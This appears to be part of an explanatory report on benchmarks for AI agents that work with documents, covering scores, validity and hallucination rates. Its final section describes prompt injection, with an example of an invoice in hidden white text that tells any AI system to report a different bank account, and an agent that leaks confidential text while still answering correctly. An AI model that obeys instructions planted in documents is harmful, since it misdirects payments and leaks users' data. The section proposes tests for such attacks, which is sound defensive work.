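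MADQA is the closest of the four document benchmarks to its ceiling. People given the right pages scored 99.4%, about 17 points above Gemini 3 Pro, a model from several releases ago. On AGORA, 306 of the 362 questions (85%) were solved by at least one of the eight models, so a single agent that combined their strengths would score well above 59.4%. None of the four benchmarks was saturated at its last published score, but those scores are at least three months old.

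APEX-Agents shows how quickly such scores can become outdated. The best result in Moonshot's July table was 43.3%. Mercor's later leaderboard, *APEX Benchmarks*, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% ± 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% ± 4.9. Mercor has published a revised version of the tasks, so part of the increase may come from the revision. The order of the two leading models is uncertain because their ranges overlap.

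When most agents pass most tasks, counting failures can separate them better than counting successes. The testing firm Signal65 reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 jobs in its PINNACLE test. Signal65's score is the ratio of a baseline model's errors to the tested model's, with some errors weighted more heavily. Fable 5.1 made 42% fewer weighted errors than the previous leader, Claude Opus 5, a difference that would be hard to see in two success rates close to 100%. But the score can depend on very few failures. Fable 5.1 failed only four jobs, so two more failures would raise its failure count by half.

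### What the score is a measure of

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its builders say it measures. MADQA's builders examined this using Bean and colleagues' 2025 framework, and tried to separate the intended ability from other reasons for a high score. Their checks on keyword matching and guessing are useful because each tests for a specific shortcut.

The builders' third check concerns vision. They had Gemini 3 Flash review the evidence pages, and it classified 57% of the questions as benefiting from more than running text. Not all of these questions require vision, however. The Semtools agent, which works from converted text, scored 72.6%, and it could hardly have scored above 43% if they did. The builders acknowledge that good text conversion is a workable alternative, so a high MADQA score is evidence that an agent can use document structure, but weaker evidence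 that it can interpret page images.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* describes the framework as a way to "certify the benchmark's integrity". That claims too much, because the framework only checks for shortcuts inside the test. It can't show that an agent with a higher score will be more useful in an office. Researchers could test this by giving a dozen agents with known scores a company's own past questions and checking whether the agents rank in a similar order. The papers on OfficeQA Pro, MADQA and AGORA report no such comparison.

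To judge whether a benchmark score applies to real work, we have to consider how closely the tasks resemble that work. Many jobs involve finding a figure across several reports, matching its units and calculating a total. An agent that can't do this with Treasury tables will probably struggle with a company's ledgers. A high score is less informative than a low one, because colleagues' files are messier than public archives. But employees often ask the kind of easy question that the benchmark's builders removed, so an agent could do better at work than its score suggests.

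A correct answer is also more useful when people can tell that it is correct. If an agent is right 70% of the time but gives no sign of which answers are wrong, a careful employee has to check them all. If checking an answer takes as long as finding it, as it might for a long calculation from scans, the agent saves no time. An agent that is right only 60% of the time but reliably marks its doubtful answers could be more useful. OfficeQA Pro, MADQA and AGORA give no credit for marking doubtful answers.

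Some newer tests cover more of what an agent has to do. Signal65 includes questions whose answers aren't in the documents and measures how often a model makes something up. In September 2026, the rate was 0.7% for Fable 5.1, 7.6% for Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These models would look much more alike on a test in which the documents contained every answer.

MKA requires agents to produce finished work instead of a number. They receive files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, and produce slide decks, spreadsheets, reports or marked-up images. A judge running on GPT-6 Luna marks each result against about 70 weighted criteria. Fable 5.2 scored 57%, Gemini 4 Carbon 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%, but the main score counts only the harder criteria, so these percentages don't show how much of the work each agent completed. The format lets Artificial Analysis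 measure something much closer to professional output than AGORA does, but the scores depend on thousands of separate judgements by a model.

According to the MADQA paper, the benchmark leaves out other parts of document work. Agents only answer questions, so the test can't show whether they would edit a contract correctly or enter the right amount in a payment system. Mistakes in that work can also be more serious than losing one mark on the benchmark, since a wrong payment may be hard to reverse.

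### Hostile instructions in documents

MADQA contains only harmless documents, and its builders warn that a good score is not evidence that an agent is secure. An agent reads its user's request and the documents as text in the same context window, so someone who controls a document can attack the agent by writing instructions into it, which is known as prompt injection. For example, a supplier could send an invoice with white text on a white background telling any AI system to report a different bank account. A person would not see this text, but a parser might pass it to the agent with the rest of the invoice.

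The danger depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only answers questions might give a false figure, while one that also has web access could send confidential text to an outside address. If its answer was still correct, the user might never notice the leak, and exact matching would give the agent full marks.

Benchmark builders could add such attacks to an existing corpus with fairly little work. They could plant instructions in some of the files an agent is likely to open, ask the ordinary questions, and record the agent's answers and any forbidden actions in its trace. They would also need harmless documents that contain instructions, such as a policy manual that tells staff how to calculate a refund. Otherwise an agent could pass by ignoring every instruction it reads, which would make it fail at ordinary office work.
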